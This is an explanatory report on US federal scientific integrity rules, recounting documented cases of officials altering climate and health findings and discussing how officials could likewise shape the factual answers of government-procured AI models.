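# Scientific integrity rules as protection for the factual accuracy of government AI models

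## What counts as political interference with a fact?

The United States government employs scientists to study questions such as how fast the climate is warming, where a hurricane will come ashore and whether a vaccine is safe. Political appointees run the agencies where these scientists work, and some have rewritten, delayed or suppressed findings they disliked. In response, agencies adopted scientific integrity policies, written rules on how they conduct, review and communicate science and how they handle reported breaches. More recently, the government has begun to buy artificial intelligence (AI) models, write their instructions and use them to answer the public, which gives officials a second place to change facts they dislike.

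The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates science policy across agencies, including integrity policies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' budgets and directs their management and purchasing, including purchases of AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the government's central purchasing and writes sample contract terms.

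### Definitions

As late as 2022, some large health agencies were telling staff to keep politics out of their findings without defining what that meant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined four of them, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) found that none had a definition of political interference or a procedure for reporting it, and none identified any formal internal complaints between 2010 and 2021. Employees at three of the four described incidents they considered interference. GAO interviewed only 16 employees, ran a confidential hotline and did not verify the accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how often interference occurred. The lack of formal complaints is even weaker evidence of its frequency, because the agencies had not defined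 what counted as interference.

*A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023), guidance from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, gives the fullest federal definition of interference: "inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science". Its examples include censoring, suppressing and distorting findings. Interference is political when political officials commit it or political considerations motivate it.

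Individual departments define interference differently. The March 2025 version of the *Scientific Integrity Policy of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* includes any inappropriate shaping of science that undermines impartiality or professional judgment, whatever the motive. The Department of Justice's September 2025 policy uses the broader term "inappropriate influence" but limits it to conduct that is dishonest, misleading or otherwise against department policy. An open order to delay a study until after an election is not obviously dishonest, so it would count only because the same policy forbids delay for "inappropriate purposes", a phrase the department does not define. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) has no entry for political interference in its definitions, although the order prohibits violations of scientific integrity in general terms.

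In most of these texts, political interference essentially means changing, delaying, suppressing or discrediting a factual finding for political reasons and without scientific grounds. Both conditions must hold. If an appointee has an arithmetic error corrected because the report is politically unwelcome, the correction is not interference, because it has a scientific ground. An editor who garbles a table by accident is not interfering either, because there is no political reason for the change. This definition is slightly narrower than the council's, which counts an appointee's unjustified edit even without a political motive.

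The lack of a scientific ground is usually easier to establish than the motive, because motives are private, while anyone with access to the drafts can ask who changed the text and what evidence that person offered.

### Misconduct and honest disagreement

Research misconduct has a settled federal meaning: fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Department of Commerce defines fabrication as making up data or results, falsification as manipulating materials or changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, and plagiarism as taking another person's ideas or words without credit. A scientist can commit misconduct without any political motive, for example by inventing measurements to get a paper published. The definition doesn't cover a press officer who holds back a sound study for a year. HHS accordingly calls misconduct only one of the ways an agency can lose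 scientific integrity.

Misconduct and political interference overlap. An official who alters the data in a report for a political reason has also falsified it. The National Science and Technology Council extended its definition of misconduct to anyone "ordering, advising or suggesting" the act, but HHS and Commerce left that clause out of theirs. Read literally, the shorter definition covers a scientist who obeys an order to falsify data but may not cover the appointee who gave it. This is one reason a rule against misconduct cannot replace a rule against interference.

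Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from interference because the two can look identical from the outside. In either case, one person at an agency may say the number is 30, another may say it is lower, and the published report may use the lower number. The council cautions that differences of scientific opinion are "not necessarily" inappropriate influence. In a legitimate dispute under its model policy, the dissenter puts the objection and the reasons for it in writing. If the two sides cannot agree, either outside reviewers consider the question and their results are made public, or the dissent goes into the file that the decision-maker reads. This process preserves both the original finding and the objection, whereas one of them tends to go missing when an official interferes.

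FDA officials told GAO that they would route a complaint about political interference through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes, which does not mention politics, and would refer the political part to the department's inspector general. The dispute procedure is a poor fit because it settles which reading of the data is better, while a complaint about interference depends on who changed the text and why. The change can be improper even if the original finding later proves wrong.

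### A finding and a policy

A president or an agency head may also believe the scientists and still choose a different policy from the one they recommend. This is usually lawful, and in a democracy it has to be, because evidence alone cannot settle how much money a saved life is worth or who should bear a risk.

The standard account of the distinction comes from a 1983 National Academies study of how federal agencies handle toxic chemicals. In the *Recommendations* chapter, the study committee separated risk assessment, which describes the likely health effects of an exposure as accurately as possible, from risk management, which weighs those effects against costs and other consequences and applies value judgments to reach a decision. The committee added that a decision to leave a substance alone should rest on an accurate assessment as much as a decision to restrict it should.

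Interfering with a fact is different from making a policy decision that accepts it. Suppose agency scientists estimate that a solvent, at the levels now common in factories, will cause 30 extra cancers among every 100,000 workers exposed over a career. One official changes the 30 to a 3 before the report is published, with no new data or analysis. Another official publishes the 30 but declines to limit the solvent because the substitutes cost too much.

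The workers may fare equally badly under both officials. But the second has left the number available for a union, a court, Congress or the next administration to use in arguing that the decision was wrong. The first has interfered with the finding and made the decision look as though it needed no defense.

Now suppose that a third official doesn't change any number directly but asks the scientists to replace one assumption with another. Data on low exposures are usually thin, so assessors extrapolate from higher ones, and more than one method may be defensible. If the official prefers a method because it yields 3, the motive is political even though the stated ground is scientific. The National Academies committee conceded that risk assessment "cannot be made completely free of policy considerations", and recommended that agencies adopt uniform guidelines for such assumptions and explain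 any departure from them in writing. These measures leave a gray area, but they require anyone who changes the method to get a better number to do so where others can see it.

The council's model policy restricts scientists as well as officials. Officials may not alter findings or direct scientists to alter them, and agency scientists speaking in their official role may not judge government policy without prior approval. Our invented toxicologist may tell a reporter that the estimate is 30, but she needs permission to add that the solvent should be banned.

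Gretchen Goldman, who co-chaired the group that wrote the 2023 framework, and two colleagues write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that changing a number or silencing a scientist is a clear violation. They add that many disputes arise where it is uncertain which part of a decision was scientific. Provisions in the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act require decisions based on science, so the public can see where the science stops and the policy begins, but many other decisions have no such marker.

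Much of what critics call an assault on science falls outside the definition. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group where Goldman and her co-authors work, counted 576 "attacks on science" over about a year and a half in its 2026 statement *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference*. It classed roughly a third of them as potential violations of scientific integrity. The group has good reason to count generously, yet it left most of the attacks out of that category. Budget cuts and dismissals can harm research more than an edited paragraph can, even when no official has changed a finding.

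### The recurring methods

Officials who do interfere with findings have a fairly small repertoire:

- Adding doubt: an official inserts words such as "may" or "uncertain" where the evidence does not call for them.
- Deleting: a passage, a chart or a whole chapter disappears before publication.
- Delaying: a finished study sits in review until the decision it bears on has passed.
- Overruling publicly: a senior official contradicts the finding in a speech or press release, without new evidence.
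- Controlling who may speak: press officers decide which scientists may answer reporters, and about what.
- Replacing the people: an appointee removes the scientists or outside advisers whose work produces the unwelcome findings.
- Replacing the source page: an official takes down the web page that stated the finding, or puts a new text at the same address.

Most of these actions can also be legitimate, as when reviewers hold back a paper because they have found mistakes or agencies reassign staff for routine reasons. The National Science and Technology Council tries to distinguish interference from legitimate action by its purpose. Demanding to clear a paper before release is improper unless the aim is to check its technical merit or give advance notice, and reassigning a scientist is improper when the aim is to undermine the science. The council's list of examples also includes misrepresenting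 how uncertain a result is. The list does not explicitly include public overruling or replacing web pages, but the council did not mean it to be exhaustive. Replacing a web page matters more than it used to because an AI model may look up the page and repeat what it finds.

### Language models and who controls them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to users' questions. Given a question, the model calculates a probability for every short piece of text, often part of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to give higher probabilities to the pieces that actually came next in the training text. Later training, standing instructions and any documents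 the model can search can also change its answers.

The software usually picks each piece of text with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, which is the main reason the same question can get different answers. In the solvent example, if a model puts 90 percent on "30" and 10 percent on "3" for the estimate, about ten in every hundred answers will give the wrong figure even if no official has interfered. The probabilities can also change with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, new search results or an update to the model. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone interfered. Investigators can compare an edited report with its earlier version, but with a model they need to compare how often it gives each answer.

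The distinction between findings and policy applies directly to AI models. A factual answer responds to a question that evidence can settle, such as how many cancers a solvent causes. Whether the government should ban the solvent is a policy question, so a model can decline to take a side on it without withholding a fact.

A government AI model can pass through several organizations before anyone reads its answers. The developer trains it, the vendor sells it to the government, sometimes as one component of a larger product, and the deploying agency sets it up for use. One company can be both developer and vendor, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to agencies on buying LLMs, describes purchases through resellers and other intermediaries as common. Such a vendor may add its own filters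 or instructions to the developer's. It may also know rather little about how the model was trained, in which case what an agency can find out depends on whether the developer will cooperate.

Some agencies whose work centers on science already use AI models. HHS (2026) reports that FDA has given all its staff an upgraded internal AI tool, Elsa 4.0, and that the National Institutes of Health uses a platform called CHIRP to summarize scientific literature and draft documents. A skewed answer from such a tool could end up in a public document and reach people who have never used the tool.

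Finally, a government can affect models that it does not buy. As a customer, it can write requirements into a contract and cancel the contract if the vendor will not meet them. It has no such contract for a model that a company offers to the public, but it can regulate the company, investigate it, or make known its displeasure with an answer. Both kinds of pressure can apply to the same model, since a developer may sell the government the model that everyone else uses.

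The Office of Management and Budget's memo covers only the first route, because it applies to LLMs that agencies procure and expressly excludes regulation of other people's AI. Its drafters recognized that governments can change models by regulating them, since agencies that want extra information may ask a vendor about any modification made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. The memo has no equivalent question about modifications made to satisfy the federal government, though a more general question about anything in training that affects the factuality of a model's output might reveal some of them.

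## How have officials altered climate and weather science?

In four cases between 2002 and 2019, investigators obtained enough drafts, emails and testimony to help identify which officials wanted to change what the public was told. Three cases arose under Republican presidents and one under a Democrat. Since 2025, officials have acted more openly, but much of what outsiders know about their reasons comes from brief official announcements.

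### The White House edits of 2002 and 2003

In 2002 the George W. Bush administration set up the Climate Change Science Program to coordinate climate research across federal agencies. The program drafted a strategic plan and sent it to the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) and other offices for comment. CEQ's chief of staff, Philip Cooney, was a lawyer who had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where he had led the climate team.

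According to the House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), Cooney and a colleague made at least 294 edits to the plan over four rounds of drafts. The committee counted 181 that exaggerated or emphasized scientific uncertainty and 113 that played down the human role in warming. Dozens of each kind survived into the plan that the administration published in July 2003. Many were only a word or two long:

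| Draft | After editing at CEQ |
|---|---|
| "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas" | "Warming temperatures may also affect Arctic land areas" |
| "recent warming has been linked to" | "recent warming has been indicated as potentially linked to" |
| "potentially severe impacts on goods and services" | "potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts on goods and services" |

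Any one of these changes could pass for ordinary scientific caution. Rick Piltz, a senior associate at the program, later testified that together they gave an already cautious draft "an enhanced sense of scientific uncertainty".

Cooney went further in editing a national report on the environment that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing. He deleted a quotation from the National Academy of Sciences that blamed rising temperatures on greenhouse gases from human activities. He replaced it with a statement that "some activities" emit gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation. He also added a reference to a study, funded by his former employer, that disputed the Academy's view of past temperatures. He wrote "These changes must be made" on the cover sheet.

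EPA staff warned the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, that accepting the edits would bring severe criticism for "poorly representing the science" and that fighting them could antagonize the White House. Whitman removed the whole climate section before releasing the draft report in June 2003.

Cooney testified that he was one of several reviewers and had only made recommendations, and the House Oversight Committee minority stressed that he did not have final responsibility for the documents. This defense has some merit. The program's managers accepted about 80 percent of the roughly 110 revisions that CEQ proposed to another document, the program's annual report to Congress, so the number of edits does not show how many falsehoods were introduced. But the managers objected in writing to some of the other revisions, and Cooney wrote "no" next to several of their alternatives. In one sentence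 he had added that better climate models would give information on the effects of warming only "in the long run". The managers answered that research was already providing this information, but the phrase still appeared in print.

Cooney also maintained that his scientific comments followed a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences, written for the president. The report did contain caveats, and it could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part of the warming. But his claim is hard to reconcile with his edits, because he drew on the caveats while deleting or weakening the conclusions they qualified, including the sentence he cut from EPA's draft.

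The House committee opened its inquiry under a Republican chairman and finished it under a Democratic one. The American Institute of Physics (2007) reported that members adopted the findings on a party-line vote. The committee's conclusion that the administration had run a "systematic effort" to mislead the public is therefore contested. The wordings in the table come from the drafts, so they do not depend on the vote.

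The public learned of the edits from Piltz, who resigned from the program in March 2005 and gave marked-up drafts to the New York Times. The paper published excerpts that June, almost two years after the plan came out. Cooney resigned within days and took a job at ExxonMobil. The White House said he had already been planning to leave. No one disciplined him, and he had been out of government for more than two years when the committee issued its report.

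Reviewers kept editing after he left. In July 2006 Thomas Karl, who directed the government's climate data center, was due to testify to the same House committee. A CEQ official changed Karl's statement that human influences "dominated" modern climate change to "affected". The Office of Management and Budget deleted a sentence giving a probability above 95 percent that humans were largely responsible for many of the observed changes, and its reviewer asked whether this was Karl's "personal opinion" or the administration's position.

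The reviewer also asked for a source, which was fair. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that assesses climate research, put its own confidence at only a little over 90 percent the following year. But the reviewer treated the probability as something an administration could have a position on, when it was a finding to be judged on the evidence. Karl's agency managed to keep some of the wording that reviewers wanted to weaken.

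### Deciding which scientists could speak

Officials could also choose who explained a finding without changing the finding itself. Kent Laborde, a press officer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department's weather and climate agency, had to send requests for climate interviews to the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) for approval. He told the House Oversight Committee that he knew of no other subject that required this.

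In October 2005, the television network CNBC asked NOAA for an interview with Tom Knutson, a climate modeler, about whether warming was affecting hurricanes. A Commerce Department communications official asked what Knutson thought. When the official learned that Knutson expected a very small increase in intensity over almost a century, he replied, "why can't we have one of the other guys on then?" The other two scientists attributed the recent hurricanes to natural cycles, but both were busy. Laborde was instructed to tell CNBC that NOAA had no time to talk about science during an active hurricane, an explanation he did not consider accurate.

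James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was treated the same way two months later. National Public Radio asked to interview him about global warming. George Deutsch, a political appointee in NASA's press office, consulted "the 9th Floor", which he later testified meant the press secretary. Within two hours of the request, he had offered the interview to a headquarters official instead. The network declined and kept asking for Hansen. According to an affidavit by Leslie McCarthy, who handled public outreach at Hansen's institute, a career press officer then left her a message threatening "dire consequences" if Hansen went ahead. Hansen did not give the interview.

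Hansen took his complaint to the New York Times in January 2006. Deutsch resigned the next month after it emerged that he had not earned the university degree on his résumé, an issue separate from Hansen's complaint.

Fourteen senators then asked NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to investigate. Investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and reviewed more than 10,000 pages of documents. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from late 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases and in the access it gave reporters. ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion* quotes another passage, which describes scientists who censored themselves and others who "simply gave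 up".

The senior press officials, who were political appointees, replied that many of the draft releases were badly written or too technical. The investigators found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive. Without trying to decide who was right about the climate, they treated any change of meaning that press officers made on their own as "presumptively unreasonable", because the scientists had the expertise and the press office's job was to convey their results accurately.

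The Hansen decision was less clear-cut. The inspector general found that officials refused the interview partly because they feared Hansen would discuss policy, which an agency may ask its scientists not to do in their official role. But an agency can instead tell a scientist to keep to the science, and the inspector general concluded that the refusal broke NASA's procedures.

It is uncertain how high the responsibility went. NASA insisted that a junior appointee had made the decision alone. The inspector general found that the appointee had acted in line with how the whole press office was handling climate, but saw no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had ordered the decision. The White House science office never answered the investigators' requests for more interviews, which weakens that last finding.

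NASA's inspector general found no interference with the research itself. In a separate audit of how four NASA centers released technical results, none of 287 authors reported suppression by management. The House committee cited a Union of Concerned Scientists survey in which 46 percent of the federal climate scientists who responded had perceived or experienced pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" from various communications. The figures are compatible because the audit concerned technical publication, while the survey covered communications of every kind. Scientists who felt pressure may also have been more likely to answer the survey. A NASA scientist could apparently publish a result in a journal and still see it weakened in the news release, the version most people were likely to encounter.

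### The drilling report of 2010

The Obama administration's case concerned what experts had endorsed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the Interior Department prepared a report on offshore drilling safety and asked outside engineers to review its technical recommendations. The executive summary also included Interior Secretary Ken Salazar's recommendation for a six-month moratorium on deepwater exploratory drilling, which the engineers had not reviewed.

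In the early hours of May 27, an aide to Carol Browner, the White House energy adviser, sent back two edited versions of the summary, according to a Politico story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Interior Inspector General*. In the published text, the sentence about expert peer review came right after the moratorium recommendation. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General compared the drafts and found that the White House edit "led to the implication that the moratorium recommendation had been peer reviewed".

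The edit would have led readers of the summary to believe, wrongly, that engineers had reviewed the moratorium. That was an error of fact, even though no one had altered a measurement and the moratorium itself was a policy choice that Salazar was entitled to make.

Several of the experts protested that officials were using their names "to justify" a political decision (Los Angeles Times, *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading*, 2010). Every Interior official whom the department's Office of Inspector General interviewed denied intending to mislead anyone. The department apologized to the experts by conference call, by letter and in person. A federal judge who blocked the moratorium that June also criticized the summary.

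The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, concluded that the department had "not definitively violated" the Information Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of what agencies publish, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010). That left little ground for disciplining anyone. The Republican-led House Natural Resources Committee later questioned her independence because she had expressed interest in the permanent post while investigating the administration that would fill it. Still, her office attributed the misleading edit to the White House. It could not establish a motive, and the edit may have been a careless rearrangement made late at night.

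### Hurricane Dorian

On the morning of September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian neared the Bahamas, President Donald Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, the Birmingham office of the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". The Birmingham forecasters testified that they had not seen the president's tweet, and the Commerce Department's inspector general found nothing to contradict them. The forecasters had been taking calls from worried residents, including four before the president tweeted.

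Trump kept returning to the subject, and on September 4 he displayed an official forecast map that someone had extended into Alabama with a marker. The next evening his acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. Mulvaney wrote that the weather service appeared to have intentionally contradicted the president, and that he wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both".

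In an unsigned statement on September 6, NOAA noted that its forecasts had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama. It criticized the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products".

The criticism of the Birmingham tweet was misleading, though arguably accurate. On the morning of the tweet, one NOAA map gave a small corner of Alabama a 5 to 10 percent chance of winds above 39 miles per hour, so the tweet's promise of no impact was slightly too strong. But a forecaster in Birmingham explained that the office usually looks for a probability of 30 to 40 percent before it issues even a watch, the milder of its two alerts. The same map gave Cuba the same chance, although the storm would have had to turn due south to get there. The probabilities for Alabama had also been falling for days. Neil Jacobs,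 an atmospheric scientist who was NOAA's acting head, called the criticism "splitting hairs".

Jacobs nevertheless helped write the statement. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020), he and his communications director, Julie Roberts, spent that day in a conference room at Commerce headquarters while a department lawyer, David Dewhirst, typed the statement on his iPad. Jacobs and Roberts said they had objected to naming Birmingham but others had overruled them. Commerce officials remembered no such objection. No one can check the earlier drafts to settle the disagreement because Dewhirst did not save them. Roberts had also deleted relevant text messages from her government phone.

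Jacobs believed he could lose his job. The inspector general found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire him, but considered his belief reasonable given who was asking. Jacobs told investigators that if he resigned or refused, the department would put out something worse, so he stayed and softened the wording. The inspector general assigned much of the responsibility to Dewhirst and to Ross's chief of staff, Michael Walsh, neither of whom had any known training in meteorology.

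Four people complained under NOAA's scientific integrity policy, and the agency's scientific integrity official hired the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent nonprofit, to investigate. Volz (2020) accepted the Academy panel's findings on NOAA's behalf in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*. The panel rejected a complaint that NOAA had improperly restricted forecasters from talking to the press during the storm, because NOAA normally routed press calls through headquarters. But it found that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the policy by issuing the statement and by leaving the Birmingham office out of drafting it, and that they had acted intentionally, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the rules.

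The policy covered only NOAA personnel, so the panel could not rule on Mulvaney, Ross, Walsh or Dewhirst. It found only two people in violation, and by Volz's account they had twice recommended removing the mention of Birmingham from the statement. Volz recommended that the Commerce Department adopt a policy covering its political leaders. Responsibility within NOAA still mattered, because only the agency's name gave the statement weight, and Jacobs let it go out under that name.

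The decision called for training and new procedures but no penalty. Jacobs denied violating the policy. The American Institute of Physics reported that Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist, who had filed one of the complaints, regretted the lack of punishment. Roberts had already moved to another part of the Commerce Department. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as NOAA's administrator, a post he had held in an acting capacity during the storm.

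According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), the inspector general accused the Commerce Department of having "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" the release of her full report. The department denied this. The report eventually came out, and it described harm beyond damaged reputations. Leaders at some weather offices received so many calls about the statement that they turned off their phones and lost touch with emergency managers on the day the hurricane made landfall in North Carolina.

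### Changes since 2025

In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, a report on how climate change affects the United States that Congress has required at least every four years since 1990. The administration told them by email that it was reevaluating the report's scope under that law. At the end of June the website that hosted the five earlier assessments went offline, though copies survived elsewhere. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later told CNN that the administration was reviewing them and would issue updated versions.

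Dismissing people before they have written a report does not alter a finding, and a new administration may reasonably want a different scope. Scientists objected that local governments rely on the assessments to plan for floods, heat and fire. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited researchers to publish the work in a joint collection instead.

The Energy Department published a report on climate science that July. Wright had picked its five authors, all known for disputing mainstream views of the danger. They concluded that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. EPA cited the report in its proposal to repeal a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. In a foreword, Wright wrote that he wanted a more open debate and had not controlled the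 authors' conclusions.

More than 85 climate scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages that accused the five of selecting evidence, misrepresenting studies and avoiding proper peer review. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had set up the group. He dissolved it, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. In February, EPA repealed the 2009 finding on legal grounds rather than on the disputed science.

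This was in some ways more honest than what Cooney did, because the authors signed their names, the department invited public comment, and opponents could reply point by point. But a minister who chooses only dissenters largely decides in advance what they will find. Readers who wanted to compare the report with the government's previous assessment could also no longer find that assessment on the site built for it.

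In June 2025 NOAA also closed climate.gov, its main site for explaining climate science to the public, and redirected visitors to another NOAA address. A banner there attributed the move to an executive order on "gold standard science". Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, object that the administration has never explained which part of the order the site violated. They work for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which monitors federal websites and has recorded more than 1,000 instances of what it calls information suppression since Trump returned to office. That total includes pages on environmental justice and clean energy, so it is not a count of altered scientific findings.

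In a plainer example, EPA edited its page on the causes of climate change in December 2025, removing the explanation that burning fossil fuels is driving recent warming and leaving only natural causes. A spokeswoman responded that EPA no longer took orders from "the climate cult" and that the old page was still available in an archive, neither of which is a scientific reason for the change.

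## How have officials altered health science?

Most documented disputes over health findings involve the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks diseases and advises the public on preventing them. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are both part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary is a political appointee.

### The CDC director's testimony of 2007

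On October 23, 2007, CDC director Julie Gerberding testified to the Senate environment committee about climate change and health. The Office of Management and Budget had cut her written statement to six pages, from 12 according to the American Institute of Physics or 14 according to ABC News' *Scientists Denounce Global Warming Report 'Edits'* (2007). The office had also edited Thomas Karl's climate testimony the year before.

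Most of the deleted text described how warming could make people ill, such as by spreading diseases through food and water. John Balbus, a physician at the advocacy group Environmental Defense, posted both versions online. The deletions Balbus (2007) quotes include the statement that CDC "considers climate change a serious public health concern". Gerberding did tell the senators that heat waves could strain public health systems, and she named specific diseases when they questioned her.

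The White House said that its science adviser, John Marburger, and his staff had found the draft inconsistent with that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That would be a good scientific reason if it were true. Senator Barbara Boxer, the committee's Democratic chair, responded by publishing the panel's report and the draft side by side, according to California Healthline's *U.S. Senate Democrats Fault White House for Edited CDC Testimony*. The panel's report had a whole chapter on health and covered many of the same risks. If any sentences in the draft overstated the panel's conclusions, reviewers could have corrected them and kept the rest.

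Gerberding agreed with the administration that the cuts were part of a normal review, according to Physics Today's *Climate Change Testimony Was Edited by White House* (2007). The president could dismiss her, so her agreement is not strong evidence that the review was normal. Fox News reported that a CDC official who had seen both versions told reporters anonymously that the White House normally changes testimony but had been unusually "heavy-handed" this time.

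Jason Burnett, who had recently left a senior post at EPA, gave better evidence of motive in July 2008. He wrote to Boxer that the vice president's office and the White House Council on Environmental Quality had wanted the health consequences of climate change removed from the testimony. The council had asked him to help persuade CDC, and he had refused because he thought the draft was accurate. EPA was then considering whether greenhouse gases endangered public health. Finding that they did would have pushed the agency toward regulating them, and a CDC director's statement to that effect would have been hard to dismiss.

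Howard Frumkin, who directed CDC's environmental health center, had already given Congress the missing material in testimony in April 2008, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *After Denials, White House Caves on Censored Gerberding Climate-Health Testimony* (2008). Congress received it about six months late because of the deletion.

### CDC's weekly report in 2020

CDC publishes much of its new research on outbreaks in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a journal that doctors and health departments follow closely. In 2020 two political appointees at HHS spent months trying to change or block the journal's articles on COVID-19. Michael Caputo, a political operative loyal to Trump, was the department's chief spokesman, and Paul Alexander was a health researcher he had brought in as an adviser.

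Many of their emails became public through a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee on the pandemic, chaired by James Clyburn. On August 8, 2020, while the president was urging schools to reopen, Alexander objected to an article that CDC had already published on the risks to children. He demanded that CDC add language or "pull it down and stop all reports immediately", according to a letter from Clyburn (2020) to the department.

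CDC left the article up. But Charlotte Kent, the journal's editor in chief, told the subcommittee that she was instructed to delete Alexander's email and understood that the order came from CDC's director, Robert Redfield. Redfield responded that he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments and was committed to the journal's independence. Both accounts may be true, since a director can protect a journal from an appointee and still not want the appointee's email found. HHS did not provide the email when the subcommittee asked for it.

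Other attempts had some success. On September 9, Alexander told Caputo by email that CDC had changed its wording in two places under his pressure. One was the opening sentence of a report on how the virus spread among younger people, according to The Boston Globe (2021). Alexander may have exaggerated his influence to impress his boss, so the email is better evidence of what he wanted than of why CDC changed the sentence. Caputo's team also delayed an article on hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that Trump had promoted as a treatment, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group that sues for government records. Delaying an article about a drug that patients are already taking makes it much less useful.

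Clyburn counted at least 13 scientific reports that HHS officials had tried to alter or block. The appointees also targeted the journal's editing process, which CDC changed after the health secretary, Alex Azar, warned it to "get in line", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump’s CDC changed coronavirus reports under political pressure, U.S. House panel finds*. Such a change can matter more than any single edit because it affects future articles.

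HHS denied political interference with CDC's reports. Alexander had research training, and some of his objections were at least phrased as scientific ones. An adviser who thinks a paper overstates the risk to children is entitled to say so. But he often judged the reports by whom they would hurt. In an email that the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published in 2022, he called a forthcoming report "garbage" designed "to hurt the public and the administration", and wrote that Redfield should start firing people in large numbers because CDC was "working against the President daily".

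Officials including Redfield and his former deputy, Anne Schuchat, described a wider pattern in which the White House and its allies bullied staff and threatened their jobs, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Some staff resisted by keeping their distance. Clyburn (2021) recounted in a letter to Alexander that a senior CDC official told the subcommittee that Alexander's requests had surprised her and that working with him could make people think he was influencing the journal's scientific integrity.

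The campaign ended after reporters learned of it in September 2020. HHS announced Alexander's departure within a week, and Caputo took medical leave.

### Why employees did not report interference

GAO's 2022 audit of four health agencies helps explain why the press learned of the emails before any integrity official did. Some CDC and FDA employees told the auditors they believed political interference had changed public health guidance or delayed publication of COVID-19 findings.

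Employees told GAO that they had not reported the interference because they feared retaliation, did not know how to report it, or believed that their leaders already knew. Leaders sometimes did know. CDC Director Redfield, for example, knew about Alexander's August email.

A presidential memorandum of 2009 had already required agencies to have the kind of procedures that GAO found missing. The preparedness office, which coordinates the medical response to emergencies, relied on the department's integrity policy, which did not contain them either, Government Executive (2022) reported. (Rick Bright, who ran a research agency within that office, took his complaint to an outside investigator in May 2020.)

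Agency officials told GAO that they could handle allegations case by case, or that employees could go to the department's inspector general. But an employee who fears retaliation needs to know in advance who will read the complaint and what will happen next. Of the four agencies, only the National Institutes of Health covered political interference in its integrity training.

HHS agreed with GAO's seven recommendations, which were mainly that the agencies write procedures and train their staff to use them. For a follow-up report, GAO asked a panel of experts what else might protect the same agencies. The experts considered it inappropriate to distort or misuse the science behind a decision.

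### Two disputes under Democratic presidents

In December 2011 President Barack Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered FDA to refuse a manufacturer's application to remove the age limit on nonprescription sales of Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive. The pill can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it within about three days of having sex. Pharmacies could sell it without a prescription only to those aged 17 or over. FDA's reviewers had concluded that younger girls could use it safely without a doctor, and the agency's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed.

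Sebelius was the first health secretary to publicly overrule FDA on a drug approval. Hamburg disclosed the disagreement the same day in a statement that gave her agency's conclusion and said that Sebelius had rejected it. Sebelius also published her reasons, noting that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11 and arguing that the manufacturer's studies had not covered girls that young.

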